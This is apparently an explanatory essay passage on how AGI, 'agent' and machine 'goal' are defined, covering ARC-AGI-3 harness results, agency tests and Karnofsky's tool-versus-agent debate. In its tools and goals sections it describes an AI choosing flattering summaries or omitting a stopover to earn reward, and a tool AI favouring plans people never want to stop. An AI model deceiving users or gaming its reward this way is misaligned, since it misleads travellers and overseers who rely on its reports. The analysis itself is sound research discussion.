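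Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast quoted by Information Age. He thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and saw no significance in declaring it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, posted his first reaction, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, on the model's launch day (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance but denied that its test results proved AGI. He wanted to know how robust its abilities were, and he called his own verdict very tentative.

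### Two scores on the same games

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs Chollet's ARC puzzles. The older puzzles were static pictures, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games.

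ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, such as one recording the turn number and the player's position, direction and lack of items. Because these notes survived, Business Standard is not quite right to say that the standard test stripped out the model's memory after every move. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that they still fitted.

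ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much Astra works through before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra performs about the same at every effort setting with the adapter, but with only its own notes it does far better at the highest settings than at the low ones. This suggests that Astra's trouble on the Standard harness was less in working out the games than in remembering what it had worked out.

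The table also accounts for a suspicious difference between two reported scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* repeats a report that an early draft of the launch announcement gave 98.6 per cent and the published version 99.9. Both scores are in the table, at different effort settings, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that it reports the best score at any effort. Choosing the best of six scores makes a model look better, but the lowest of the six was still 96.7 per cent.

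The adapter score is fairer for comparisons with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra failed on more than a third of that test.

ARC Prize also compared Astra's move count on each level with the median among people who finished it, drawn from about 500 members of the public who had played the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines began to win.

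ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games cover only a small sample of human skills, and they have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize had also warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's result. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raised a similar objection in comments to Information Age. He thinks the games measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, but doubts that any single test could cover the "general" in AGI.

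### What the definitions count

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement: paid work, levels of skill, a profile of mental abilities, or the efficiency of learning. Astra's results mean something different under each kind of definition.

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In OpenAI's own launch figures, Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a business process of several steps, more than double the 18.1 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But these figures compare Astra with other models, not with people, so they don't show whether it outperforms humans. Live Science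 also reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol on an independent test, GDPval-AA, a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. To apply the charter's definition, researchers would need to compare models with people on unsupervised tasks from a large share of all jobs.

They would also have to decide what "most" means. Suppose an AI outperforms people at office work, which makes up 60 per cent of an economy's wages but only 45 per cent of its working hours. The AI then outperforms people at most work by wages but not by hours, and neither measure includes parents' unpaid childcare. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter contains a value judgement, because what is economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She asked why economic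 value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all.

*Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, sets no single threshold for AGI. Aguilera Briones explains that it rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do, and treats autonomy as a third matter. The performance levels, which correspond to percentiles of human ability, rise from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". *Levels of AGI* classed the language models of its time as "Emerging AGI". It described "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, as closest to what people had usually meant by the term. Astra's results on mathematics and software are far beyond most people's, but they settle its level only in those fields. Rating it as a general system would require its human percentile on a broad range of tasks, including ones it is bad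 at, and the percentage of benchmark problems it solves does not provide that. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Legg of Legg and Hutter, evidently thinks that AGI is still to come. Inc. Russia reported in late November that he had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and thirty-two co-authors proposed defining an AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities. They took the abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard model in psychology that builds on Cattell's division between fluid and crystallised intelligence, and adapted human tests to machines. The models they tested were strong in knowledge but very weak in some basic functions, above all in storing long-term memories. The definition requires a system to match the adult in every ability,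 so one that scored 100 in nine abilities and 0 in memory would not be an AGI, despite averaging 90.

Whether Astra still has this weakness depends partly on what counts as memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work. A psychologist testing a patient's memory would not allow notes, but an employer probably would. Aguilera Briones says that nobody has settled how the testing conditions for machines should compare with those for people, including whether the machine may use tools. Until somebody settles this and runs the full set of tests, it will be unclear whether Astra meets this definition. High scores in mathematics cannot answer that question, because knowledge and reasoning were never the main weakness.

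Astra's strongest evidence is its learning efficiency. It needs fewer moves to master an unfamiliar game than the typical person who finished. But Chollet's formula also divides by what a system has before it starts, and Astra started with the results of OpenAI's largest training run. ARC Prize tries to make up for this by building the games from very basic knowledge that any person has, so that other knowledge should be of little use. Even so, the result shows efficient learning of only one kind of game, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. There is no comparable count for learning to settle a quarrel between colleagues or run a small shop.

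Organisations can also write a definition that Astra passes. The consultancy Forrester published criteria for AGI in August 2025, which require a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build its own software tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra meets them. Forrester deserves some credit for publishing the criteria a year before Astra. But it also says that Astra loses what it has learned at the end of a session, that its collaboration is limited, and that the first stage of AGI works "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system that needs close supervision would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

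### An arrival claim under five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording is his own, but he thinks it captures a common line of argument. He applied the four kinds of definition above and a fifth, which counts superiority over people at a chosen set of tasks. The claim could pass only under the fifth, and only if one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. It did not pass under DeepMind's framework or the psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions. He could not judge it under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

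He also found a possible equivocation in the phrase "outperforms a well-educated adult". It sounds like the demanding psychometric standard, which requires parity in every ability, but the evidence for the claim is superiority at many separate tasks, which is much easier to show. An AI might write a better essay than a graduate, solve harder equations and know more law, yet be unable to remember on Friday what she told it on Monday. Someone who accepts the claim because of those strengths may wrongly believe that the AI has met the psychometric standard.

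The study has obvious limits, which Aguilera Briones admits. He chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and nobody else has checked whether they would get the same results. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. For learning efficiency he relied on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, where the best competition entry of 2025 reached 24 per cent. OpenAI reports 95 per cent for Astra. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, but "near the floor", his description of what a system might score on novel reasoning, is no longer accurate. Applying the definitions again would probably show that Astra passes the available tests of learning efficiency but doesn't meet ARC Prize's full definition. The psychometric definition and DeepMind's levels would need new measurements, and there would still be no economic verdict, for the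 same reason as before.

His more general prediction has held up better. He expected that new evidence of ability would not end the dispute, because the definitions have different criteria. Astra then nearly completed a benchmark on which, according to Forrester, leading models had been scoring about 1 per cent, and the dispute intensified. This supports his prediction only modestly, because Astra did not supply every kind of evidence that people had asked for. Marcus, for example, wanted evidence about open-ended work.

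Aguilera Briones draws on critics who argue that any measure of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities matter. Johnson's objection to the charter is one example, but the point applies to its rivals too. Under the psychometric definition, memory is essential and physical skill is left out, while ARC Prize rewards a player for using few moves but not for being pleasant to play with. Even so, once people have fixed the jobs, the weights and the human comparison, whether Astra outperforms workers is a question of fact, though deciding that this is the fact that matters is a value judgement.

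It therefore makes sense to ask who chose the definition and what they gain from it. Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but says that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. For some years, a contract with Microsoft also gave the term legal consequences. Aguilera Briones says that such an interest does not make a definition false but should be disclosed, and he discloses that he would gain professionally if governments adopted his proposals.

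### Which disagreements are about Astra

Chalmers's test can separate verbal disputes from substantive ones. Suppose Brockman and ARC Prize could not use "AGI", "general intelligence" or any close synonym. They would still agree on both scores and on what each harness preserves. Brockman has said he expects abilities to remain jagged, so he can accept that Astra may do badly at things outside the games. It is hard to find a claim about Astra that he has made and ARC Prize has denied, so their disagreement looks largely verbal. Brockman applies "AGI" to a system that is useful for a very wide range of computer work, while ARC Prize keeps the term for one that can learn anything a person can.

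Brockman and Marcus also expect different things. Marcus expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and thinks Astra will do best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Brockman expects an AI that can do almost any intellectual task at a computer. They could settle this by watching Astra plan a conference or sort out a company's accounts.

Even here, part of the disagreement may be about what "AGI" means. Marcus would presumably be more willing to use the term if Astra proved robust, but Brockman might keep using it even if Astra did not. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who claim AGI have redefined it. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar surroundings, and that some now use it for high benchmark scores or economic usefulness.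 This history matters if a speaker uses the old meaning to impress people and the new one to defend the claim, but it doesn't help predict how Astra will handle the accounts.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. On OpenAI's internal test, the rate of *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact, fell from 12.2 per cent for Sol to 4.2 per cent for Astra. On Artificial Analysis's own test, it fell from 92 to 51 per cent. The two tests gave such different figures that a hallucination rate means little apart from the test that produced it. According to Live Science, two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed that OpenAI had changed its published rate to 2.0 per cent after the launch and then changed it back. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across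 long documents. On the firm's overall index the two models are almost level, at 61.2 and 60.9. Live Science presents the flat index as contradicting OpenAI's results, but OpenAI printed both figures in its own tables, and a model can improve greatly at unfamiliar games while hardly improving on an average of other tests.

OpenAI claims that Astra is better than earlier models at filling in routine gaps in a request and at asking questions when the answers could change the outcome. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. Booking a nine-hour stopover for a traveller who asked for something "not too expensive" is the same fault, and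 a benchmark with precisely stated tasks would not detect it.

By November people were having the same argument about "superintelligence". After a mathematician at Anthropic, another AI company, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with its model Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. Some replies in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) dispute this, saying that superhuman self-driving cars already carry customers. Better data on accidents and breakdowns could settle that dispute, but not the question of whether a machine that proves great theorems and cannot drive is superintelligent.

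Marcus has at least committed himself to a testable claim. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks, and when Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. If so, an AI could fail all ten and still be an AGI in Forrester's sense, but Marcus and Brundage could settle their bet without agreeing on what "AGI" means.

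## When is a program an agent?

Companies now tend to call any program that works without step-by-step supervision an *agent*. They took the word from AI researchers, who had never agreed on its meaning. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word to a 1973 paper that described "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent illustrates the confusion with two papers from the same recent AI conference. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to train programs at tasks such as hide-and-seek. Both are about "agents", but a test built for either system would reveal little about the other.

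### Six senses of the word

The broadest definition comes from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes their definition of an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because it has a thermometer and a switch. So do the chess engine, the booking agent and a supermarket door that opens when somebody approaches.

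The same textbook also has narrower ideas of an agent. According to *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025), Russell and Norvig say that agents, unlike mere programs, run under their own control, persist for a long time, adapt to change and take on goals. A *rational* agent acts to achieve the best expected outcome, so somebody has to say which outcomes are good. If all that matters is keeping a room near 20 degrees, a thermostat is rational in a small way, because its one rule is about the best it can do with a switch. If the heating bill matters as well, it falls short, because it heats the house even when nobody is home. The booking agent that chose a nine-hour stopover was rational if only the fare counted.

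AI companies use "agent" more narrowly still. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In practice, this usually means a language model in a loop with tools. Ordinary software sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request for, say, a flight search. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished. A chess engine is not an agent in this sense because it contains no language model.

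Developers who split a job among several calls to a language model often describe the result as a multi-agent system. Benthall and Clark call this usage "watered down" and compare the split to dividing a program into subroutines, which gives no part a new goal. They define "agentic AI" commercially, as software that takes several connected steps inside a company's business. They say a robot that explored the deep sea by itself and collected unknown creatures would be "extremely cool" but not agentic AI by that definition.

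In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors proposed a definition of minimal agency meant to cover both animals and machines. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, list its three conditions: an agent must be distinct from its environment, it must be able to start an interaction, and goals or norms must guide its behaviour. The third condition is the hard one for machines. If any goal counts, a thermostat meets the condition because it has a target temperature. If the norm must be the system's own, the thermostat fails because the householder chose the temperature, whereas a bacterium that swims towards sugar passes because it will starve without food. Wissuchek and Zschech contrast this definition with a 2004 list by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which requires interactivity, autonomy and the ability to learn, but no goals. The thermostat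 fails that list because it doesn't learn.

Many philosophers require more. On what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the intentional view, an agent acts because of its beliefs and desires. For example, a man reaches for a cup because he wants coffee and believes there is some in it. Other philosophers count unplanned acts, such as leaping up to dance, as agency. Still others distinguish a dog, which eats when it is hungry, from a person, who can ask why she eats when she is anxious and resolve to stop. The booking agent is a hard case on the intentional view. It may write "the traveller wants a low fare" before it picks a flight, but philosophers can dispute whether this text expresses a belief that causes the choice.

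Bruiger's standard is stricter still: an agent must be a living organism that maintains itself. Biologists call such a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing. A cell, for example, makes the molecules and membrane that keep it a cell, and it dies if it stops. Bent mentions a related distinction between *behavioural* autonomy, the flexible pursuit of goals in changing surroundings, and *constitutive* autonomy, the ability of a system to organise itself and maintain its own identity. The booking agent has some behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy, because people build it and pay for its electricity, and its continued existence doesn't depend on whether a booking succeeds.

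| Sense of "agent" | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts for the best expected outcome | Yes, if only the temperature counts | Nearly, if only winning counts | Depends on what counts as a good trip |
| Language model in a loop with tools | No | No | Yes |
| Minimal agency | Only if a norm set by someone else is enough | The same | The same |
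| Acts on its own beliefs and desires | No | No, on most views | Disputed |
| Maintains itself as an organism does | No | No | No |

The senses do not form a neat ladder. A bacterium meets Bruiger's standard but contains no language model, while the booking agent is an agent to its vendor and not to Bruiger. (In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, which is a different idea again.)

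### Kenton and colleagues' experiment

Most of these definitions leave an observer to judge whether a system is pursuing anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment instead. The paper starts with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would still have been the same size. A company that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared less about price. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

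They illustrate the method with a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

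and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that has learned the odds goes right.

The experimenter then changes one part of the setup at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and the mouse switches to going left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it also switches to going left. Its policy depends on what its actions do, so it passes the test.

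Some further changes reveal what the mouse is after. If the experimenter hands out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If instead the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops responding to the location of the cheese as well, which shows that it had been adapting its choice because of the effect the choice would have. From results like these, the procedure labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese its *utility*, the thing it values for its own sake.

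Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives correct labels under certain assumptions, some of them demanding. Every agent must choose the best available policy in every altered version of the situation, and the experimenter must be able to alter each part separately. The procedure also wrongly labels two agents that share a utility as one, such as a person and a robot that both work towards what the person prefers.

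A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold and make the room colder. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. If the rules of chess changed so that the player who is checkmated wins, a trained engine would keep trying to checkmate its opponent until its developers retrained it.

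The booking agent is a less clear case. Suppose an airline changes its website so that "Continue" cancels the booking, and a notice on the page explains this. Training has finished, so the numbers inside the language model stay the same, but the agent may read the notice and press a different button. That looks like adapting to a change in the effects of its actions. But one could also say that its policy was always "read the notices and press accordingly", and that only its observations have changed.

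### Abel and colleagues' reference frames

The choice between those two descriptions is the kind of choice that interests Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first making several commitments, which they call a *reference frame*. They start from a four-part version of Barandiaran's definition and argue that each part needs a commitment of its own:

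- A boundary between the agent and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person, depending on the activity. For a learning program, the boundary might take in the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- A set of causal variables that decides whether the system is the source of its action. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down does not seem to be the source of its fall, but a bird does seem to be the source of its flapping.
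- A principle for telling real goals from trivial ones. Someone could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't rule such goals out. Any behaviour at all is consistent with a reward that is always zero, since every action then does equally well.
- A rule about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it looks adaptive, but it always gives the same output for the same input, so it also looks rigid.

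Agency requires all four properties, and each depends on a commitment, so "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" concludes that agency depends on the frame. Its argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

They also cite Kenton and colleagues in support, which might suggest that the mouse experiment measures only the experimenter's choices. Kenton and colleagues do accept that their labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the model, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the reading's correctness a utility. If the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the experimenter leaves out the reading's correctness instead, the blueprint is the decision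 and the thermometer becomes the utility.

This limits the method, but once somebody has chosen the variables, an experiment can still prove their predictions wrong. Anyone who predicts that the bare thermostat will adjust to a cooler is mistaken, because the room will get colder whatever frame they choose. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people can still measure it. Someone who denies that the thermostat is an agent can agree about every experiment with someone who says that the thermostat and its engineers together are one.

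Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the commitments arbitrary. An investigator who wants to know whether a retrained recommendation program will learn to exploit its users has good reason to include the training process. The designers can be left out when an engineer only needs to predict what an installed thermostat will do tonight. Abel and colleagues mention that one could choose a frame by its usefulness for prediction and explanation, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Their argument is a stronger objection to asking whether a thermostat is *really* an agent without specifying a boundary or purpose. It also shows that Kenton and colleagues' definition is incomplete for language-model agents until somebody decides whether following a notice counts as a new policy or as an old policy with a new input.

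### Degrees of agency

Several researchers now rate systems on a number of scales instead of looking for a sharp line between agents and other programs. Bent also sets a minimum standard. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue adaptable goals through multi-step plans, and keep some record of the environment's state from one interaction to the next. A thermostat that only reacts does not meet this standard, and a chess engine probably doesn't either, because Bent rules out fixed optimisation targets, even though the engine may plan much further ahead than any booking agent.

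Bent rates each system that passes as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A personal assistant that makes travel plans and remembers its user's preferences is rated intermediate on every dimension except learning, where it only reaches the threshold. A robot vacuum cleaner also counts as an agent. It is intermediate in temporal coherence, because it stores maps and a cleaning history, and in autonomy, because it can return to its charger when the battery is low.

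Bent does not apply the minimum standard consistently. Bent excludes *expert systems*, programs that answer questions using rules written by people, partly because they do not learn. But learning is not one of the three minimum requirements, and Bent counts the vacuum cleaner as an agent while saying that it cannot improve with experience.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from 0, where a system can do only what its *principal* (the person in charge of it) dictates, to 5, where it does everything without oversight. A booking agent that asks its user about critical decisions would be at level 3. Goal complexity also runs from 0 to 5. A system at 0 has no goal, one at an intermediate level can break a goal into subgoals, and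 one at 5 can generate its own goals and interpret vague instructions.

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical things. A system with comprehensive powers scores 3, 4 and 5 in the same three cases. A system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. A program that recommends trades therefore differs in efficacy from one that carries them out, even if both contain the same model.

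The scales work less well for the example systems. A thermostat acts on physical things with limited powers, so it scores 3 for efficacy. The booking agent doesn't fit any of the three environments. The airline's website is not a resettable simulation, the agent can pay without a human intermediary, and it touches no physical object. If it counts as acting through people, and its powers are limited, it scores 2, lower than the thermostat, although it can empty a bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say, however, that the scores are only rough guides and that each kind of use needs its own analysis.

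Lassiter and Bent's compendium, published in September 2026, keeps Bent's five dimensions and collects ways to measure them. One measure of navigation scores each goal an agent reaches by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route it took. An agent that walks 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5. A measure of tool use gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. A booking agent that, in ten opportunities, makes the best use of a tool seven times, misuses one twice and ignores a better one once scores (7 − 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45.

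Such numbers make systems easier to compare, but they measure skill, not agency. A tourist who takes a long route to the museum is a worse navigator than a taxi driver but just as much an agent. Someone who reads a low score as a low degree of agency confuses how well a system works with what kind of thing it is.

| What the scales rate | Bent; Lassiter and Bent | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
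| Working without direction | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Dealing with the environment | How sophisticated the system's perception and actions are | How much the system can change, and how much is at stake |
| Goals | Complexity of goal-directed behaviour | Complexity of goals |
| Learning | A separate dimension | No separate dimension |
| Memory and consistency over time | A separate dimension | No separate dimension |
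| Range of tasks | No separate dimension | Generality |

The frameworks differ because Bent wants researchers to be able to compare and reproduce one another's work, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to match oversight to risk. A crude program that opens the gates of a dam would rank low on the sophistication of its actions but high on efficacy. Neither framework gives weights for combining its dimensions, so "more agentic" has no definite meaning when one system is more autonomous and the other has more complex goals.

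### Tools and agents

The meaning of "agent" also matters to a debate about how to build powerful AI safely. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tool AI from agent AI in a criticism of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of AI. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then presents the result in a form people can understand, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Route-planning software is a tool, since it suggests a road and the driver decides whether to take it. If somebody asked a tool AI to prevent human suffering and it proposed killing everyone, people would see the proposal and reject it.

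Stuart Armstrong objects in *Tools versus agents* that the safety of a very powerful tool would depend almost entirely on its summaries. A realistic plan would be a long series of payments, emails and computer commands without the label "kill everyone", so people would have to rely on the AI to explain where the steps led. If the AI selected summaries that people would later agree were good, it might select a harmful plan with an attractive description. He also argues that a plan people would abandon halfway does not achieve its aim, so a tool that looks for effective plans will favour ones that people never want to stop. He concludes that a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent.

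Some commenters replied that Armstrong had assumed a system whose reasoning nobody could inspect. One argued that a tool only reports which plans would lead to a high value of some quantity, and doesn't try to bring that value about. Another answered that this depends on how the AI evaluates its plans. If the evaluation accounts for how people will react to reading a plan, the AI is choosing its output for its effects, whether or not it can act in any other way.

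The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies will prefer systems that can act, because these will outperform systems that have to wait for a person to approve every step. Gwern adds that acting makes a system better at thinking, because the methods that teach a program to choose moves in a game can also teach it to choose which data to study, how long to spend on a problem and when to look something up.

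Companies have become interested in agents, as Gwern expected. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. But a sales target isn't evidence that agents work better without a person in charge, and companies might still require human approval for expensive or irreversible decisions.

Under Chalmers's method, the parties would avoid the words "tool" and "agent", but they could still ask whether a person approves each action before it happens, and whether the program selects its output for its effect on the reader. These questions are independent. One version of the booking program might list three flights and wait for approval, while another pays for one immediately. Karnofsky's distinction separates these two versions. But if the developers trained the waiting version on how often travellers accept its first suggestion,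 it might learn to describe a nine-hour stopover as "time to explore Madrid". Armstrong's worry would then apply even though a person approves every purchase.

Kenton and colleagues' test can address the second question. They discuss a proposal to stop recommendation programs from pushing users towards extreme views by rewarding the programs for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. If developers build that model from records of how people responded to past recommendations, a change in those responses will change the model and therefore the program's policy. So the program may still be adapting to its influence on people. An experimenter could test the booking program similarly, by retraining it on travellers who ignore cheerful descriptions and checking whether it stops writing them.

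Without using either word, people can still disagree about whether a person could understand a very complex plan well enough to refuse it, and about how much speed or ability a system loses by waiting for approval. Karnofsky's proposal looks better if people can understand the plans and the losses are small.

### What a clearer claim would specify

Someone who calls a program an agent should first say what they count as part of the program, because the same test can give different results for the language model alone, the model with its loop and tools, and the whole arrangement including training and developers. They should then say which sense of "agent" they mean, since a program can be an agent in the vendor's sense without having any desires. If they treat agency as a matter of degree, they need to say which property varies.

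For many practical purposes, a description of what the program may do is more useful than any of these labels. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which people using AI agents hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how much the agent might do. Some also misunderstood when they should take over. A company could tell the traveller that its program searches any airline's website, holds a seat for a day, asks before it spends more than 200 euros, and remembers his preferences until he deletes them. He could check each of these statements without knowing whether the program is an agent.

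## What does it mean for a machine to have a goal?

Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, and many definitions of an agent require it to pursue some. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, complains that definitions like these leave "goal" undefined and do not make clear whose goals they mean. People use the word for at least five different things. Suppose the traveller's booking agent had the following history (the details of its training are invented):

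- What the designers intended. The developers want travellers to enjoy their trips and come back to the service.
- What the user asked for. The traveller wants a trip to Lisbon in the second week of May, "not too expensive". A flight that lands at three in the morning would meet this request and still disappoint the developers.
- What training rewarded. The developers could not wait for people to travel, so they gave a reward of 1 whenever the program reached a confirmation page and a reviewer liked its written summary. It could earn this reward by leaving a nine-hour stopover out of the summary.
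- What the system represents internally. Researchers who examine the network might find that it keeps track of how many steps remain before a confirmation page, and find nothing in it that corresponds to a reviewer.
- What best predicts its behaviour. An observer might predict nearly every booking by assuming that the agent is after the lowest fare on the first page of results. It chooses that fare even from an airline whose payment page always fails, so that no confirmation ever appears.

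A reward function can differ from what its developers intended even when the code has no mistakes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. A developer might reward short journeys because travellers usually prefer them. The agent would then lose reward for booking a slow coastal train, even for a traveller who wanted it.

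Bruiger would not accept any of the five as the agent's own goal. He distinguishes a goal from a command, which a machine obeys automatically but a true agent may refuse. He thinks that only a self-maintaining system has goals of its own, and that its final goal is to keep existing. If somebody ordered Deep Blue to improve its chess by taking over the internet, the result might be catastrophic, but Bruiger would blame an insane human decision.

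Bruiger is right that giving a system a command does not guarantee that it has the corresponding goal. But he also says that a system that does not maintain itself can have only its programmers' goals, which is harder to accept. Neither the developers nor the traveller wanted the agent to pick the lowest fare on the first page regardless of everything else, yet someone who knows that it does so can predict which ticket the traveller will get. Bruiger himself admits that programs nobody wrote by hand, such as neural networks, are the tricky case.

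### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

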